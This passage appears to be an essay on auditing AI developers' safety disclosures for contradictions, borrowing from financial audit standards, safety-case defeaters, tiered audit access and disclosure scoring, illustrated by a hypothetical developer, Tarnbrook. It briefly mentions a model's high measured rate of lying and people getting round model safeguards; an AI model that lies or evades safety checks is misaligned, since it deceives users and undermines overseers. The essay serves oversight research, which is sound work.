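Financial auditors have followed a similar routine for years. A company's annual report contains its accounts along with other material, such as the directors' description of its strategy and risks. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 720 (Revised)* (2015), the auditor of the accounts also has to read this other material. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

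A financial auditor agrees with management which documents make up the annual report, obtains the final versions, and keeps a copy of the material outside the accounts. The auditor then compares selected figures and statements in that material with the accounts and with what the audit found. If something important doesn't match, the auditor discusses it with management and decides whether the other material is wrong, the accounts are wrong, or the auditor has misunderstood the company. AI auditors should consider the same three explanations, because a contradiction may come from their own misreading.

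If management refuses to correct an error, the auditor takes the matter to the board or its equivalent. If that fails, the auditor can describe the error in the audit report or, where the law allows, resign.

The IAASB also suggests asking management for a reconciliation, which is a calculation that connects two differing figures, and checking its entries and arithmetic. Tarnbrook's auditor could ask for one that gives the number of biology and hacking requests and the results for each version of Heron. This would be harder to invent than a general explanation.

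A financial auditor can compare other material with a set of accounts that the auditor has already examined in detail. An AI auditor has no such reference for Tarnbrook's four documents, any of which could be wrong. For material unrelated to the accounts, the financial auditor only has to stay alert for signs of error, including internal inconsistencies, so a conflict among three statements about safety could go unnoticed. The standard also doesn't normally cover separate reports on subjects such as sustainability or product responsibility, so it probably wouldn't cover a system card.

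An auditor of AI safety disclosures should save the version that the public saw, because AI developers have replaced published files without a new label. The IAASB, by contrast, lets financial auditors work from the copy that the company gives them, without checking that the website shows the same text.

Some evidence on how well this routine works comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK and examined 30 audits by six large firms. Its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) found that the quality of the work varied considerably, even within the same firm. Auditors concentrated on figures and left less evidence of work on subjects such as strategy. Only ten of the 30 audits included visible checks on whether the company's list of main risks was complete. Some companies' internal assessments of their prospects covered different risks from their published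 statements, and the auditors hadn't noticed.

The FRC linked this variation to a lack of specific instructions. The firms' procedures mostly repeated the requirement to read and consider the material. AI safety documents contain even more prose, so simply telling an auditor to check them for consistency would probably produce equally uneven work.

The review's own copyright notice is probably wrong. It gives the year as 2017, but the review covers audits of accounts for periods ending in December 2017, and auditors can't finish an audit before the period ends. As in Tarnbrook's documents, a reader needs all three claims to see the problem.

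The UK has since tightened its rules. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) requires auditors to carry out whatever procedures they judge necessary to identify material inconsistencies, and to understand, as far as necessary, how the company prepares the other material. It applies to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it works. Auditors still choose the procedures, so the quality of the work could remain uneven.

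### Keeping a record of objections

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They call an objection to that argument a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there could be unexpected turbulence higher up.

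A defeater can weaken a claim without contradicting it. Turbulence higher up is a reason to doubt that the drone is safe, but it doesn't prove the drone will crash. Auditors of AI disclosures will find many such objections while looking for contradictions, and should list them separately. For example, Tarnbrook chose its own refusal test, which is a reason for caution but doesn't conflict with any of the eight claims.

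Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater. Several could also be used to record a contradiction. The auditor would record which versions of the documents conflict and under what circumstances, who found the conflict, and what that person knows about the subject. The auditor would also record every challenge and reply, and whether the matter is still open.

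Rejected objections belong in the record too. If the auditor deletes the false alarm about claims 6 and 7, the next reader will probably raise it again. Recording why the objection failed also lets others check the reasoning. If Tarnbrook later admitted that its report covered events up to 20 July, the auditor would know to reopen the question.

Gohar and colleagues tried their cards in two case studies but haven't run a study with users. The cards are a sensible way to organise an audit, but there is little evidence so far that they help people find or resolve more problems.

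### What inside access adds

An auditor who has only public documents can't tell whether the April test of Heron took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit with increasing access to a company's systems, records and staff:

| Level | Typical length | Problems it could detect | Problems it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
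| 2 | Months | Differences between policy and practice in the areas examined, and selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not examined, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

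According to the proposal, level 1 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 would cost $1 million or more, though these estimates are highly uncertain. The proposal treats levels 3 and 4 as research goals because nobody could carry them out when it was published. A check of public documents provides less assurance than any of the four levels, but it costs far less and doesn't need the company's permission.

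*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that audits "have a weak track record at detecting deliberate fraud". One example is Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The paper proposes that auditors either state that they aren't covering some kinds of deception or invest in unusually deep access and testing.

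Someone who checks only public documents should choose the first option and say so. A developer that planned to deceive the public would compare its own documents before publishing them, so a search for contradictions is better at finding carelessness and poor coordination than deception. Readers may expect more from such a search. The FRC found that many people wrongly assume an entire annual report has been audited. A conclusion such as "no contradictions found among these 120 claims, in these versions" is less likely to mislead than "the company's disclosures are consistent".

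An accurate finding about one model can also mislead readers about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls one form of this mistake "portfolio blindness". Tarnbrook might have a more capable unreleased model with weaker safeguards, and an audit of the four documents about Heron would not cover it.

The company's own staff could run much of the procedure before publication, when corrections are easy to make. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team that reports to the board could examine models, the systems around them and the company's decision-making. The team could read unredacted reports, incident records and logs, and interview staff. With that access, it could find out in an afternoon whether an outside firm tested Heron in April.

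According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, internal auditors aren't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. An internal team could still look for conflicts between claims, and an outside auditor could check a sample of its work, including conflicts the team judged harmless.

All these findings go out of date. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to age fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards, and conclusions about governance to last longest. A finding that documents are consistent holds only until the developer publishes a new document or revises an existing one. The auditor can then add the new claims to the existing list and test only the groups they belong to.

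### Vague documents and sparse ones

A developer can avoid contradictions by claiming very little. If Tarnbrook had written that it "considers outside testing where appropriate" and had left out the refusal rates, the auditor would have found nothing wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* illustrates the same problem with the claim "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify without learning anything useful. It proposes judging companies against outside standards as well as their own claims.

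An auditor can also measure how much a developer has claimed. Samadi's framework scores a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as the evidence for it, the safeguards and remaining risk, and what happens if a model crosses a threshold. It weights the categories differently and combines them into a score out of 100. OpenAI's promise to publish information about its safety tests scored 61 when Samadi tried the framework on it, and the eight weighted category scores do add up to that total.

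The framework keeps this score separate from confidence in the evidence, which Samadi rated as medium for OpenAI's promise. The clarity of a claim doesn't show whether its evidence is secret or whether the work behind it is excellent. But the framework assesses each claim separately, so Tarnbrook's claims 1, 2 and 8 could each score well.

Checking disclosures for contradictions works better when the auditor also checks how much they disclose. Suppose an auditor prepares 20 questions that every developer's documents should answer, such as which rating a model received, who tested its safeguards, and what exceptions the rules allow. An answer counts only if it is specific enough that it could be false. One developer might answer 15 questions and have two unresolved conflicts, while another answers four and has none. If the auditor published only the number of conflicts, the second developer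 would look better.

Because every developer faces the same questions, Tarnbrook couldn't improve its result by adding pages of harmless detail. But someone still has to choose the questions, and developers would learn to answer those and neglect everything else. Samadi similarly worries that a company could mention all eight categories without producing better evidence. Changing some questions each year would help but would make results harder to compare over time.

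Readers would learn more from seeing the number of answered questions beside a description of each conflict than from a single grade combining the two results. A single grade would require deciding how many answered questions make up for one contradiction, and nobody has a good basis for such a number. Contradictions also vary in seriousness, since a broken promise about outside testing matters far more than a misprinted percentage.

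### Claims that fit together and are false

Tarnbrook could have avoided both conflicts by lying, such as by reporting an outside test in May that never took place and changing the overall refusal rate from 98% to 96%. To catch this, the auditor has to compare some claims with evidence that Tarnbrook didn't produce. The outside firm could confirm when it tested Heron and which version it received. Customers could report when the filter failed, and independent researchers could run their own refusal test on the released model.

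An auditor can't check everything this way, so some of the checks should go to the claims whose falsehood would change the case for releasing the model. The IAASB similarly advises financial auditors to consider how much importance readers would attach to a figure.

The auditor should choose other claims at random, so that the developer can't predict which ones to get right. Suppose a developer has made 100 claims and ten are false. If the auditor checks 20 at random, and each check is reliable, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only two of the 100 are false, the chance falls to about 36%. A random sample will therefore probably expose widespread carelessness but miss a single lie.

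Outside evidence has weaknesses too. A researcher's refusal test might use harder questions than Tarnbrook's, and a firm that hopes for more work from Tarnbrook isn't fully independent. The auditor should record the date, version and setting of each outside result as carefully as for the developer's own claims, then add the result to the list. If an outside result conflicts with those claims, the error may be in the outside result.

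### Whether counting contradictions punishes openness

The auditor found the conflict over outside testing because Tarnbrook disclosed in its incident report when the testing began. If the company had left that out, the auditor would have found only the conflict over refusal rates. Developers will notice that auditors can find fewer conflicts when companies disclose less, and legal penalties for misleading statements give developers another reason to say less.

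An auditor can ask separately whether the developer broke a commitment and whether it was open about doing so. Suppose Tarnbrook's incident report had said: "Our framework required an outside test before release. We didn't arrange one, and we have now changed our release checklist." Tarnbrook would still have broken its commitment, and the auditor should report that, but readers would have learned about the breach and the remedy from Tarnbrook itself.

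An auditor should treat a conflict that the developer discloses and explains differently from one that it admits only when asked, or one that it denies. The explanation has to identify both the rule and the breach. A developer that gives a test date on page 40 of an incident report, without mentioning the rule, has not disclosed the conflict. xAI partly disclosed the conflict over Grok Code Fast 1's high rate of lying, because it published the result and its reason for discounting it but didn't mention its own limit.

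A developer should get only limited credit for openness, or it could keep breaking its rules as long as it announced each breach. The auditor can guard against this by tracking whether the same conflict recurs. A second release without an outside test would suggest that the new checklist hadn't worked or that Tarnbrook no longer intended to follow the rule.

Under the IAASB's standard, the audit report need only describe errors that management leaves uncorrected, so companies have a good reason to fix mistakes before the report comes out. That works well for a document nobody has read yet, but Tarnbrook's documents had been public for months, and customers may have relied on them. The auditor should therefore list corrected claims too, with the date of each correction and whether Tarnbrook found the error itself.
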